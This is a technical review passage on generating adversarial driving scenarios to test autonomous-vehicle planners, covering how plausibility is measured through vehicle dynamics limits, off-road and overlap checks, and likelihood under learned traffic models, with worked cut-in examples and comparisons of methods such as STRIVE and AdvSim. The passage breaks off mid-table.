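# Measuring the plausibility of adversarially generated driving scenarios

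## How driving scenarios are made adversarial, and what can make them implausible

Developers of self-driving cars test much of their software in simulation, on traffic scenes rebuilt from recorded drives, but most recorded driving is uneventful. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, point out that collisions are so rare that collected data hardly contain them. Tests need dangerous events that datasets lack, such as a child running into the road after a ball. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, worked with nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second traffic clips that contains no collisions. They add that the shortage gets worse as the software improves, because better software has fewer close calls to learn from.

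Engineers therefore create dangerous scenes by taking an ordinary one and changing how one or more of the other road users behave, by search or with a generative model, until the software under test crashes or comes close to it. This practice, called adversarial scenario generation, produces many failures. A simple rule-based driving program crashed in 1.2% of unaltered nuScenes scenes and in 27.4% after Rempe and colleagues altered them. But no driver, human or machine, could avoid a car that appears from nowhere two metres ahead, so an engineer learns nothing from that crash. The scenes have to be plausible as well as dangerous, and researchers use the word "plausible" for at least seven different properties.

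### A cut-in, and some vocabulary

The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle. Its planner is the software that chooses its motion using information about the road and other road users. An adversary is a simulated road user whose behaviour a generator has altered or created to make the planner fail. Most generators start from a seed scene, which is a recorded or sampled piece of ordinary traffic.

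Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a car doing 10 m/s in the next lane moves over in front of it, leaving 10 m between the car's rear bumper and the ego vehicle's front. This is a cut-in. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses it as the leading example of an interaction that planners must handle but recordings seldom show. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so if neither vehicle changes speed, they collide after 10/5 = 2 seconds. This time to collision is a common measure of criticality, meaning how dangerous a scene is for the ego vehicle. In a harsher version, the gap is 4 m and the time to collision is 0.8 seconds.

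Whether either version ends in a crash depends partly on how the simulation controls the ego vehicle. In open loop, the ego vehicle follows a fixed path, either the recorded one or a plan that the software makes once and never revises. In closed loop, the planner keeps reacting to the scene. An ego vehicle that replays a steady 15 m/s will hit the cutting-in car in both versions, whereas a closed-loop planner can avoid a crash in the version with the 10 m gap by braking lightly. In Rempe and colleagues' tests, adversaries hit a replayed ego vehicle in 43.7% of scenes, compared with 27.4% for the rule-based program, which revised its plan five times a second. Cutting in worked much better against the replay. Open-loop scores can also make a planner look better than it is. *CriticalScenes* (2026), which builds collision courses out of ordinary recordings, warns that a path close to the human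 driver's in open loop may turn out differently once the planner has to revise it in traffic that responds.

The rest of the traffic raises a similar difficulty. Popular simulators move the surrounding cars by simple rules or by replaying their recorded paths, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). A replayed car cannot react, so if the ego vehicle brakes for the cut-in harder than the original driver did, the replayed car behind may drive into it. The simulator then logs a collision that was not part of the planned attack. Zeng and colleagues do not count such collisions against the ego vehicle.

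### Danger as an optimisation problem

Behind most of the methods lies one formula, here in the notation of Rempe and colleagues:

$$\min_{Y}\; L_{\mathrm{adv}}(Y, Y^{\mathrm{plan}}), \qquad Y^{\mathrm{plan}} = f(Y, M)$$

$Y$ stands for the motions of all road users except the ego vehicle, $M$ for the map, $f$ for the planner and $Y^{\mathrm{plan}}$ for the path the ego vehicle drives in response. The adversarial loss $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is small when the outcome is bad for the ego vehicle. One suitable choice is the distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversary. The second equation makes the problem difficult because any change to $Y$ may change the ego vehicle's path. Every candidate scene therefore needs a new simulation, and many planners provide no gradient to guide the search for a more dangerous scene. Some generators try many candidates and keep the most dangerous. Others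 train a differentiable approximation of the planner and follow its gradient.

As it stands, the formula has a cheap solution, namely a car that steers straight at the ego vehicle. A plausibility term has to exclude it. Ding and colleagues write this term as a constraint: make the scene as risky as possible subject to $K(Y) \ge 0$, where $K$ encodes outside knowledge such as traffic rules or the laws of physics. The alternative is a penalty,

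$$\min_{Y}\; L_{\mathrm{adv}}(Y, Y^{\mathrm{plan}}) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{implausible}}(Y)$$

in which $L_{\mathrm{implausible}}$ grows as the scene becomes stranger and $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between strangeness and danger.

A constraint treats every scene that satisfies it as equally acceptable, so the search tends to end up at the edge of what the constraint permits. *ScenePilot* (2026) reports this drift towards extreme but feasible interactions in generators with built-in physical limits. A penalty rules nothing out, so a dangerous enough scene can score well despite almost any amount of implausibility. Somebody also has to choose $\lambda$. Rempe and colleagues, who add several penalties together, balanced them by looking over a small set of generated scenes.

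### Where the adversary's motion comes from

The most direct method is to edit a recorded path. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) models each car with a kinematic bicycle model, which can accelerate and steer but cannot slide sideways. It varies the adversary's acceleration and the curvature of its path within set limits, discards paths that would hit other road users or the recorded human driver's own route, and searches the rest for the one that gives the planner its worst score. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next trial, caused more collisions with 75 trials per scene than a genetic algorithm did with 1,600. For one planner, the share of scenes with a collision within five seconds rose from 8.5% to 32.0%. All these results are from open-loop tests. The bicycle model rules out manoeuvres that a car cannot perform,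 but it still allows ones that no driver would have a reason to perform, such as drifting across two lanes towards the only other car nearby.

Searching the latent space of a traffic model is meant to close that gap. The model learns from recordings to compress each vehicle's future motion into a short list of numbers, its latent vector, and to decode those vectors back into paths for the whole scene. The generator then adjusts the vectors rather than the paths, as in STRIVE, a system by Rempe and colleagues. Since the decoder has learned only from real traffic, its output should resemble real traffic as long as the vectors stay close to those that real traffic produces, but the adversarial loss pulls them away.

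Reinforcement learning replaces the edited path with a policy, a rule that picks the adversary's next action from the current state of the scene and improves by trial and error. The self-driving car becomes part of the environment, and the learner is the road user trying to hit it. Adaptive stress testing is an early line of this work. In one scenario from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a tree-search variant made a pedestrian enter the road, slow almost to a halt and then turn hard left into the vehicle. According to *ScenePilot*, rewarding the adversary for collisions or near misses finds failures quickly, but it may produce moves that are physically implausible or that leave the ego vehicle no chance of avoiding a collision. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) instead applies reinforcement learning to the opening arrangement of the scene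 and leaves the model that moves the cars unchanged, so any implausibility lies in the cars' starting positions and speeds.

A diffusion model generates traffic by starting from random noise and removing it in steps until paths remain. Guidance adjusts some of those steps to lower a hand-written cost function. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) produce cut-ins with a cost function equal to the adversary's mean squared distance from the centre line of the ego vehicle's lane, applied once the two vehicles are a set distance apart. When they combined cut-ins with braking in closed loop on 25 scenes, the rate of collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault rose from 4% to 23% for one planner and 26% for another. They also found that a cost function based on time to collision tends to send the adversary towards the ego vehicle's present position, which often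 causes an abrupt crash that the planner has no time to prevent. They therefore aim the adversary at where the ego vehicle will be a little later.

Guidance causes further problems when the same model also generates the ego vehicle. Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, treat the encounter as a pursuit-evasion game and improve each side's moves in turn. Zeng and colleagues show how joint optimisation can spoil a cut-in. If one cost covers both vehicles, the term that keeps the ego vehicle safe also pushes the attacker away, and the attack disappears. If the attacker instead optimises against an ego vehicle that is already responding, it keeps adjusting to the response; in their example it cut in and braked to a standstill. They therefore compute the attack against an ego vehicle that has not yet reacted,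 fix that attack, and then solve for the ego vehicle's response. That response may begin 0.6 seconds after the attack onset, the first moment the ego vehicle can observe the threat.

Other generators build driving one token at a time, as language models do with text. In *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a motion token pairs one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turning rates, and a model trained on recorded traffic gives each of the 3,969 tokens a probability of coming next. Twice a second, the generator takes the 20 most probable tokens and picks the one that brings the adversary closest to the ego vehicle, unless a second network estimates that no escape would remain. The adversary hit a replayed ego vehicle in 20% of scenes with a shortlist of 10 tokens and in 76% with 20. A shortlist of 50 raised the figure only to 79%, while the adversary's speeds moved much further from recorded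 ones. Because the shortlist filters each step separately, an adversary that takes the twentieth most probable token every time still passes, even if the model gives the whole sequence a tiny probability.

A scenario can also be built backwards from the crash. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) inserts a new car into a recorded scene at the instant of impact, with a sampled time, heading and speed, and uses a model that can predict motion backwards in time to reconstruct how the car got there. Simple rules then reject cars that hardly move while they wait for the ego vehicle to arrive, or whose path bends too sharply. In a comparison where every method had to alter a car already in the scene, *Adv-BMT* produced a collision every time, against 47% to 58% for three earlier generators. But the reconstruction keeps the ego vehicle on its recorded path and makes no allowance for it to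 react. When Cui and colleagues put a reactive planner into scenes from *Adv-BMT*, it avoided a crash in 32% of them, compared with 87% of the scenes from their own method. They take the low figure as a sign that most of the crashes were unavoidable, but that conclusion is too strong, because a different planner might have avoided some of them.

### Seven questions about the same cut-in

Researchers often combine several requirements in one phrase. Rempe and colleagues want scenes that are realistic and challenging but possible to drive through safely. *KG-ASG* (2026), which generates scenarios from knowledge about types of collision, requires semantic plausibility, motions a vehicle can execute and consistency with traffic rules.

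Whether a car can physically make a lane change depends on how fast it changes lane, not on its gap to the ego vehicle. To shift 3.5 m sideways in three seconds with smooth steering, it needs a peak sideways acceleration of about 2.4 m/s², which any car can manage. To do it in one second, it needs 22 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity, and the tyres will lose grip.

One way to judge plausibility is to measure how likely the motion is under a learned traffic prior, a model fitted to recorded driving. Given the seed scene, the prior assigns the cut-in a probability or density. Researchers usually report the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely motions. This score depends on the model as much as on how people drive. A model fitted to data without crashes may assign a very low likelihood to the motion in the seconds before a crash, even when real drivers produce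 such motion.

A scene's frequency on real roads can be measured as a count, such as cut-ins of this severity per million kilometres. That count depends on how often the seed scene occurs, in this case a slower car just ahead in the next lane. The model's likelihood is conditional on the seed scene, so a cut-in can be a likely continuation of a seed scene that almost never occurs.

Researchers usually measure similarity to recorded driving over a whole batch of scenes. They collect the speeds, accelerations and jerks (rates of change of acceleration) of many adversaries and measure how far the distribution of these values is from that in recorded driving. One highly unusual cut-in among a thousand ordinary ones will barely change the result.

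People judge whether a scene is believable, and they may reject it for reasons that no measure of speed or acceleration captures. For example, a car may squeeze into a 4 m gap even though the road behind the ego vehicle is empty.

A collision is avoidable if some permitted behaviour of the ego vehicle, starting once it could observe the threat, would have prevented it. Suppose the attack begins when the gap is 10 m and the ego vehicle is closing at 5 m/s, and that it reacts after the 0.6-second delay that Zeng and colleagues use. The gap has shrunk to 7 m by the time it brakes, so it needs a deceleration of 5²/(2 × 7), or about 1.8 m/s², which is an ordinary slowdown. If the attack begins at 4 m, only 1 m is left and the ego vehicle needs 12.5 m/s², more than normal tyres can deliver. Braking at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can on a dry road, it would still strike the other car at a relative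 speed of 3 m/s. With no delay, 3.1 m/s² would have been enough from the same 4 m. Whether the collision is avoidable in the 4 m case therefore depends on the assumed reaction time and on whether there was a free lane to swerve into.

Fault also depends on the driving rules. If the planner fails to respond to the car in the 10 m version and hits it, the crash was avoidable, but the car that cut in could still be at fault under a rule that requires a safe gap before a lane change. The ego vehicle would share the fault under a rule that requires every driver to brake for a visible hazard.

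A few of the tests constrain one another. For example, a physically impossible motion has a frequency of zero, whatever probability a model gives it. But in most cases a scene can pass one test and fail another. Moving the adversary's whole path in the 10 m cut-in 6 m back along the road shrinks the gap to 4 m. The adversary's speed, acceleration and jerk stay the same at every instant, and so does any score computed from them alone, but the collision goes from easily avoidable to practically unavoidable.

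A scenario can be plausible without revealing a fault in the planner. A distracted pedestrian might really walk into the side of a stopped car, and the simulator would record a collision even though the planner had done nothing wrong. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports that a search with the standard reward mostly found collisions for which the vehicle was not at fault. In one, the car slowed down properly while a pedestrian kept coming at it from the side. Collisions in which the car is hit from behind are similar. Rempe and colleagues found that, of all their collision types, this one most often had no solution. They attributed this to negligent following drivers, who are common on real roads.

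## Physical feasibility: whether a road user could move this way

A motion is physically feasible if some sequence of control inputs, within stated limits, would produce it on the given road, whether or not any driver would choose those inputs. For a car, the inputs are the pedals and the steering wheel. To test feasibility, an engineer needs a model of how inputs become motion, limits on those inputs, and a map of the road and everything on it.

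### Vehicle models and their limits

Many generators use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one. Measured at the middle of the rear axle, a car at position $(x, y)$ with heading $\theta$ and speed $v$ moves as follows:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = v\kappa, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\tan\delta}{L}$$

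Here $a$ is the acceleration, $\delta$ the angle of the front wheels, $L$ the distance between the axles and $\kappa$ the curvature of the path, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. The heading changes only while the car is rolling, so the car cannot turn on the spot. The simpler unicycle model replaces $v\kappa$ with a turning rate (yaw rate) that the generator sets directly, so a unicycle can spin while standing still unless an extra limit prevents it. Neither model suits pedestrians, because they can step sideways.

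The equations alone exclude little. They would let a car at 15 m/s follow a curve with a radius of 5 m, which means a sideways acceleration ($v^2\kappa$) of 45 m/s², more than four times gravity, so the limits have to exclude such a turn. AdvSim, by Wang and colleagues, lets an adversary speed up or brake at up to 2 m/s², accelerate sideways at up to 3 m/s² and follow curves with a radius as small as 5 m (a curvature of 0.2 per metre). Above about 4 m/s, the limit on sideways acceleration is stricter than the limit on curvature, and at 15 m/s it requires a radius of at least 75 m.

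Braking and cornering also draw on the same grip, which separate limits ignore. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, therefore include a friction circle among their checks:

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$$

The forward acceleration is $a_x$, the sideways acceleration $a_y$ and gravity $g$. With a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.8 for dry asphalt, the combined acceleration can reach 7.8 m/s², so a car cornering at 6.8 m/s² has about 3.9 m/s² left for braking. Their other two checks cap sideways acceleration at 3 m/s², for comfort, and sideways jerk at 5 m/s³, for feasibility. However, the easy three-second lane change from the cut-in example peaks at 5.1 m/s³, so it narrowly fails the jerk check.

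Real drivers break these limits too, so Mammen and colleagues do not expect generated traffic to pass every time. For each type of manoeuvre, they take the share of generated paths that pass all three checks and subtract the share of recorded paths that do. Their recordings contain about 44,600 manoeuvres on German motorways. A strongly negative difference points to a fault in the generator, while a positive one means the generated traffic is more cautious than real drivers are.

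Recorded traffic also fails feasibility checks because of measurement error. If a recording at ten frames a second puts a car 5 cm too far forward in one frame, the acceleration computed from its positions is off by 10 m/s². *SevDiff* (Laughter, 2026) found 376 isolated speed spikes in recordings of a Nanjing expressway, which implied accelerations of up to 53.1 m/s², and smoothed the data before using them.

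When a generator outputs positions rather than controls, the engineer has to infer the controls from the positions. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates the acceleration and curvature that would carry a car from one state to the next. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle, divides each change of heading by the distance covered and counts how often the resulting curvature exceeds 0.3 per metre. That corresponds to a radius of 3.3 m, tighter than most cars can turn. The test sets the curvature to zero below 0.6 m/s, where the estimate becomes unstable, so it misses a stationary car that spins on the spot. It also misses a car that slides sideways, because the car's heading never changes. To catch the slide, an engineer has to feed the recovered controls back into the vehicle model and check whether they reproduce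 the path.

### Searching over controls, or filtering afterwards

A generator can guarantee that its paths obey the vehicle model by searching over controls instead of positions, as AdvSim does. But AdvSim may also shift the adversary's starting position by up to 5 m in each direction, its speed by up to 5 m/s and its heading by up to 45°. A car that starts at 45° to its lane and stays at 15 m/s will travel 22 m sideways before it is parallel to the lane, even if it corners at the limit. The vehicle model allows this path, but few roads are wide enough for it.

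AdvSim's filter against unwanted collisions also removes paths that leave the road. Wang and colleagues apply it to 200,000 six-second paths for each candidate adversary. If fewer than 100 paths remain, they try another candidate. During the search, AdvSim replaces each path the optimiser proposes with the nearest one that passed the filter.

The filter restricts what the search can find. One planner collided in 32.0% of scenes with one adversary and 33.5% with two, but only 26.9% with five. Wang and colleagues suggest that feasible attacks by several cars at once are harder to find with a finite sample of paths. The limits also exclude some real dangers. AdvSim's adversaries cannot brake harder than 2 m/s², so it cannot test how a planner responds when the car ahead makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

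Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, also search over the controls of a bicycle model, but they follow gradients. They use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and simulate 20 seconds of traffic in 80 steps. With four adversaries and two controls per step, the search has 640 numbers to set. It minimises

$$C = \phi_{\mathrm{ego}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\mathrm{adv}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\mathrm{road}}$$

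The term $\phi_{\mathrm{ego}}$ is the average distance between the ego vehicle and the closest adversary. $\phi_{\mathrm{adv}}$ rises when two adversaries come closer to each other than a safety margin, and $\phi_{\mathrm{road}}$ rises as an adversary approaches the edge of the drivable area.

After each simulation, KING calculates how a small change in each control would affect $C$. Steering at one step alters the adversary's position at all later steps, and the chain rule combines these effects. A new path would also change what the ego vehicle sees and does, but KING leaves that out of the gradient. It adjusts the controls and then simulates the scene again, with the ego vehicle free to react. Omitting the ego vehicle's response from the gradient lets KING work with planners and simulated cameras that provide no gradients. It also improved results when full gradients were available. With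 180 seconds of computing per scene, KING found a collision in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 75.8% for the full gradient and 68.3% for the best of five searches that used no gradients through the simulation.

A particular collision can require motion beyond the vehicle's limits. *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generates the adversary's accelerations and yaw rates with flow matching, a relative of diffusion. At every generation step, it corrects these values so that the vehicles will meet at a chosen contact point, angle and closing speed, then clips them to the permitted range. Even in scenes that ended in a crash, the requested contact was often out of reach, with an infeasibility rate of 73% for side collisions and 29% for rear-end ones. The adversary still reached a collision because it replanned twice a second.

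Filtering out infeasible scenarios after generation is simpler, but it can waste most of a generator's output. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to cause collisions that a careful driver would have avoided. When they discarded every scene with a kinematic violation, 97.2% of these collisions remained, but only 25.0% remained for a variant that drew its actions from a single bell curve instead of a mixture of several.

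The headline infeasibility rate for the full version is 0.04%. The filter removed 2.8% of that version's avoidable collisions, so the 0.04% is probably a rate per time step, or per some other unit smaller than a scene. For the same generator, a rate per time step will be far lower than a rate per scene. The rate also depends on the road. The same adversary scored 0.00% on Chinese highways and 2.32% on German roundabouts, where paths curve much more.

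### Staying on the road and out of other vehicles

A car can physically mount a pavement or hit a lorry, but engineers usually exclude both events because they suggest that the generator does not account for the map or the traffic. Two solid objects cannot occupy the same space, but a simulator that only moves rectangles along paths will let them overlap unless someone adds a check.

These checks vary in strictness. In KING, a search fails if an adversary enters the off-road area or touches another adversary. Avoiding both is harder in denser traffic. The best of the rival searches succeeded in 75.0% of scenes with two adversaries and 62.5% with four. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, never add a vehicle that overlaps another, but only penalise a new vehicle for being outside a lane. They reason that dangerous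 scenes contain irregular behaviour, so constraints on realism have to be softer than constraints on physics.

The off-road rate is usually the share of adversaries that cross the road boundary at some point. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) compared four generators on recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. CAT, which gives a car already in the scene a collision-prone path, had an off-road rate of 12.3%. SEAL, which drives such a car with learned skills, had 19.1%. *Adv-BMT*, the system by Liu and colleagues that adds a car and works backwards from the crash, had 62.3%. COSTER, Kim and Choi's own system, takes the same approach and had 10.2%.

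*Adv-BMT* places the new car at random around the ego vehicle, whereas COSTER uses a traffic model to decide when and where a car could plausibly be. Kim and Choi swapped the parts of the two systems to find out what made the difference:

| How the system places the car at impact | Off-road rate with *Adv-BMT*'s backward model | Off-road rate with COSTER's backward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.3% | 51.8% |
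| With COSTER's traffic model | 19.4% | 10.2% |

Physical feasibility depends most on where the adversarial car is placed. A car that ends up at an odd angle across a kerb may have no route back to a lane, however good the model that reconstructs its approach. COSTER also replaces each step of the path with the nearest entry in a list of physically possible movements. One adversary in ten still leaves the road, because a movement the car can physically make may not fit the road layout.

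The comparison with CAT and SEAL is less reliable. Those two produced collision scenes from about 9% of the recordings, while COSTER did so from 74%, so the rates may come from different roads. Real drivers also cross road boundaries, for example to park or enter a driveway. Without knowing how often the recorded cars do this, we can't tell how much of the 10.2% is error.

The off-road rate also depends on which vehicles it covers. Li and colleagues' *CCFM* reports a main off-road rate of 5.4%, which covers only the surrounding traffic. The adversary left the road in 10.0% of the scenes that ended in a collision, compared with 11.2% for STRIVE and 8.7% for SAFE-SIM, a diffusion-based generator.

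Vehicles can overlap even when a generator doesn't produce paths. Laughter's SevDiff is a diffusion model that takes a requested minimum time to collision and returns 12 summary statistics for one car following another, such as their average speeds and the smallest gap between them. In 35 of 1,000 samples (3.5%), the smallest gap was negative, which would put the follower inside the leader or past it.

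In 54 of SevDiff's samples (5.4%), the mean inverse time to collision was higher than the maximum. Inverse time to collision is the closing speed divided by the gap, so it rises with danger. A mean cannot exceed the maximum of the same values, so no motion could produce these samples. SevDiff can produce them because it generates the 12 values without a rule that links them.

Laughter's main score uses only the maximum to measure whether a sample has the requested severity, so an impossible sample can still count as a success. Laughter suggests either clipping impossible values or adding a constraint during generation. The constraint looks better, because clipping a negative gap to zero would turn the sample into a bumper-to-bumper contact. Samples that pass are not proven feasible either, because twelve statistics do not determine a path. Laughter needed five extra assumptions to draw one.

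### A swerve, a wrong-way driver and a pointless stop

With suitable limits, these checks catch the impossible one-second lane change, or a car that drives through another. Other cases are harder to classify.

If a driver steers smoothly and swerves 3.5 m sideways in 1.8 seconds to miss a child, the sideways acceleration peaks at about 6.8 m/s². The friction circle allows this on dry asphalt, but it is more than twice the 3 m/s² that both AdvSim and Mammen and colleagues permit, so a check with that limit rejects something a real driver could do. If the limit is raised, the bicycle model becomes less reliable because it ignores tyre slip. According to *Comfort by Construction* (2026), the model follows real vehicles closely at the moderate sideways accelerations of everyday driving. In a hard swerve the tyres slip, and a real car may run wider than the model predicts, which can change whether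 it hits anything. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the available grip is only 4.9 m/s², so the same swerve is impossible. Near the limit of grip, an engineer therefore needs a model that includes tyre forces and has to know the state of the road surface.

A wrong-way driver can pass a physics check because the car moves normally, and a map check that looks only for the edge of the road will accept the oncoming lane. Requiring adversaries to face the direction of their lane would remove the scene, but people do sometimes drive the wrong way, so that rule would test legality or frequency, not physical feasibility. *CCFM* uses a preference instead of a rule. When it selects a type of crash to attempt, the road-layout part of the score is 0.70 for a head-on collision at an intersection and 0.05 for one within a single lane.

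Suppose a car on an empty motorway slows from 15 m/s at a steady 2 m/s² and stops 56 m later in front of the ego vehicle, for no reason. The car stays within every AdvSim limit, keeps to the road and hits nobody before the ego vehicle arrives, so these checks would accept it. Rejecting the stop requires evidence of how people drive, which no vehicle model contains. The checks also don't guarantee that the ego vehicle can avoid a crash. In roughly 20% of the scenes that Hanselmann and colleagues generated with four adversaries, a rule-based driver with full information about the traffic found no way to avoid the crash.

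## Likelihood under a learned model of traffic

A car that stops for no reason on an empty motorway passes the checks on vehicle dynamics, road boundaries and overlap. A model of how people drive can still mark the stop as strange, because it gives each action a probability or density that depends on what has happened so far. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a whole motion is a sum over its steps:

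$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid \text{history before } t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the road user's action at step $t$. Engineers can use the NLL to rank finished scenes, or build it into the search to favor attacks that are likely as well as dangerous.

### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first applied to a collision avoidance system for aircraft, searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the problem as

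$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, $a_t$ the disturbance that the search chooses at step $t$, and $E$ the set of failures, such as collisions. In their example, a car approaches a crosswalk while a pedestrian crosses. At each step the search sets six numbers: two components of the pedestrian's acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A Gaussian distribution centred on zero says how likely these numbers are, so the expected pedestrian walks on at a constant velocity and the expected sensor makes no error.

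The search uses reinforcement learning, which needs a reward at every step. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, recommend a reward based on the log-probability of the action, because log-probabilities add up to that of the whole sequence. Their own crosswalk example uses the Mahalanobis distance instead:

$$M(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

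When an action is a single number, $M$ is how many standard deviations it lies from its mean $\mu$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ extends this distance to actions made up of several numbers. For a Gaussian, the NLL of an action is $\tfrac{1}{2}M^2$ plus a constant, so a reward that followed the likelihood would square the distance, but none of the crosswalk rewards does. The step reward is $-\log(1+M)$ in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* and $-M$ in the follow-up by Koren and Kochenderfer, who describe the distance as a proxy for likelihood.

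The square can change which failure counts as most likely. Suppose a pedestrian can reach the car's path within 20 steps either by making a single lunge of 6 sigma, with every other action at the mean, or by drifting 1 sigma at each step.

| Penalty, summed over 20 steps | One 6-sigma action | Twenty 1-sigma actions |
|---|---|---|
| $\log(1+M)$ | 1.9 | 13.9 |
| $M$ | 6 | 20 |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}M^2$ (Gaussian NLL without its constant) | 18 | 10 |

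Under the Gaussian, the drift is about 3,000 times as likely as the lunge ($e^{18-10}$). Both rewards in use rank the lunge first, so a search that maximises them can return a failure that is much less likely under its own pedestrian model than another failure.

This also weakens a comparison in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. For one scene, a neural-network policy earned a total reward of −62 and a tree search earned −71. The tree search's total excludes sensor noise. The paper concludes that the network found the more likely path. These totals can't establish that, though the conclusion may be right, since the network's pedestrian walked more smoothly.

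The pedestrian model ignores the car, which is a bigger flaw than the missing square. A pedestrian departs from the mean by stopping to let the car pass, but not by walking straight into its path. In one scene, the pedestrian only had to keep walking to be hit, for a total penalty of 1.7. The paper acknowledges that real behaviour would depend on where the vehicle is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention. Koren and colleagues say the method requires accurate models of every road user, and engineers can hardly write such models by hand.

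### How STRIVE searches inside a traffic model

The traffic model in STRIVE, by Rempe and colleagues, is a conditional variational autoencoder trained on nuScenes. An encoder converts each vehicle's future motion into a latent vector of 32 numbers, and a decoder converts the vector back into motion. A prior network takes only the past and the map as input, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the latent vectors that might represent each vehicle's future.

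Training penalises differences between decoded and recorded paths, differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's, and collisions in sampled traffic. Afterwards, an engineer can draw latent vectors from the prior and decode them into new traffic. The decoder outputs accelerations and passes them through a bicycle model, so even an improbable latent vector produces a path that a car could drive.

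To attack a planner, STRIVE takes an eight-second recording, keeps the first two seconds fixed and finds latent vectors that reproduce the remaining six. It then repeats a cycle 200 times. It decodes the vectors, lets the planner drive through the resulting traffic, and adjusts the ego vehicle's own latent vector until the decoded ego path resembles what the planner did. That gives the search a differentiable stand-in for the planner. With the rule-based planner, the stand-in ended up 1.23 m from the true position on average. STRIVE also changes the other vehicles' latent vectors $Z$ to reduce

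$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} + L_{\mathrm{prior}} + L_{\mathrm{init}} + L_{\mathrm{coll}}$$

The adversarial term $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ pulls vehicles towards the ego vehicle. $L_{\mathrm{init}}$ keeps latent vectors near those of the recorded scene, and $L_{\mathrm{coll}}$ discourages driving off the road and unwanted collisions. The plausibility score is in the prior term:

$$L_{\mathrm{prior}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log p(z^i \mid X, M), \qquad w_i = \gamma_i + 0.005\,(1-\gamma_i)$$

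Here $N$ is the number of vehicles, $z^i$ the latent vector of vehicle $i$, $X$ the recorded past and, in this formula, $M$ the map. The prior weight $\gamma_i$ is near 0 for the vehicle closest to hitting the ego vehicle and near 1 for distant ones. STRIVE gives each vehicle a share proportional to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the ego vehicle, and subtracts that share from 1 to get $\gamma_i$. If two cars are 2 m and 5 m from the ego vehicle in a scenario with a single time step, the nearer car's share is about 95%, so its prior weight is about 0.05 and the other car's is about 0.95.

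The weight therefore removes nearly all of the prior's effect on the most likely adversary, whose motion matters most. At the minimum weight, an NLL of 300 counts as 1.5. Rempe and colleagues weakened the prior because the training data contain no collisions, and a strong prior made it difficult for adversaries to hit the planner.

### Is STRIVE's adversary more plausible?

Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a baseline they called Bicycle. Like AdvSim, Bicycle directly optimises the accelerations of one preselected car. It penalises hard acceleration and unwanted collisions but uses no learned model. The ego vehicle replayed its recorded path.

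| Adversary's motion | STRIVE | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| NLL under STRIVE's prior | 323.4 | 962.9 |
| Acceleration | 0.98 m/s² | 2.00 m/s² |
| Off-road collisions | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Distance to the nearest recorded ego path | 0.72 m | 0.97 m |

The NLL gap is less decisive than it looks because the score comes from STRIVE's own model. Bicycle produces no latent vectors, so Rempe and colleagues searched for vectors that reproduce its paths. They gave matching the path a weight of 10 and staying likely a weight of 0.01. Bicycle's NLL may therefore be high partly because the decoder has difficulty reproducing its paths. The other three measures also favour STRIVE, and they are better evidence that it helps because they do not use the traffic model.

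The comparison covers only the 139 scenes in which both methods caused a collision. STRIVE caused a collision with the replayed ego vehicle in 43.7% of roughly 500 scenes, so the comparison probably leaves out about a third of its successes. If crashes in those scenes required more unusual driving, STRIVE's adversaries are less plausible on average than the table suggests.

Another experiment targeted the rule-based planner and removed parts of the objective. The figures below come from 33 scenes in which every version of the objective led to a collision.

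| Version of STRIVE | Adversary's NLL | Adversary's acceleration | Adversary's off-road rate | Other vehicles' NLL |
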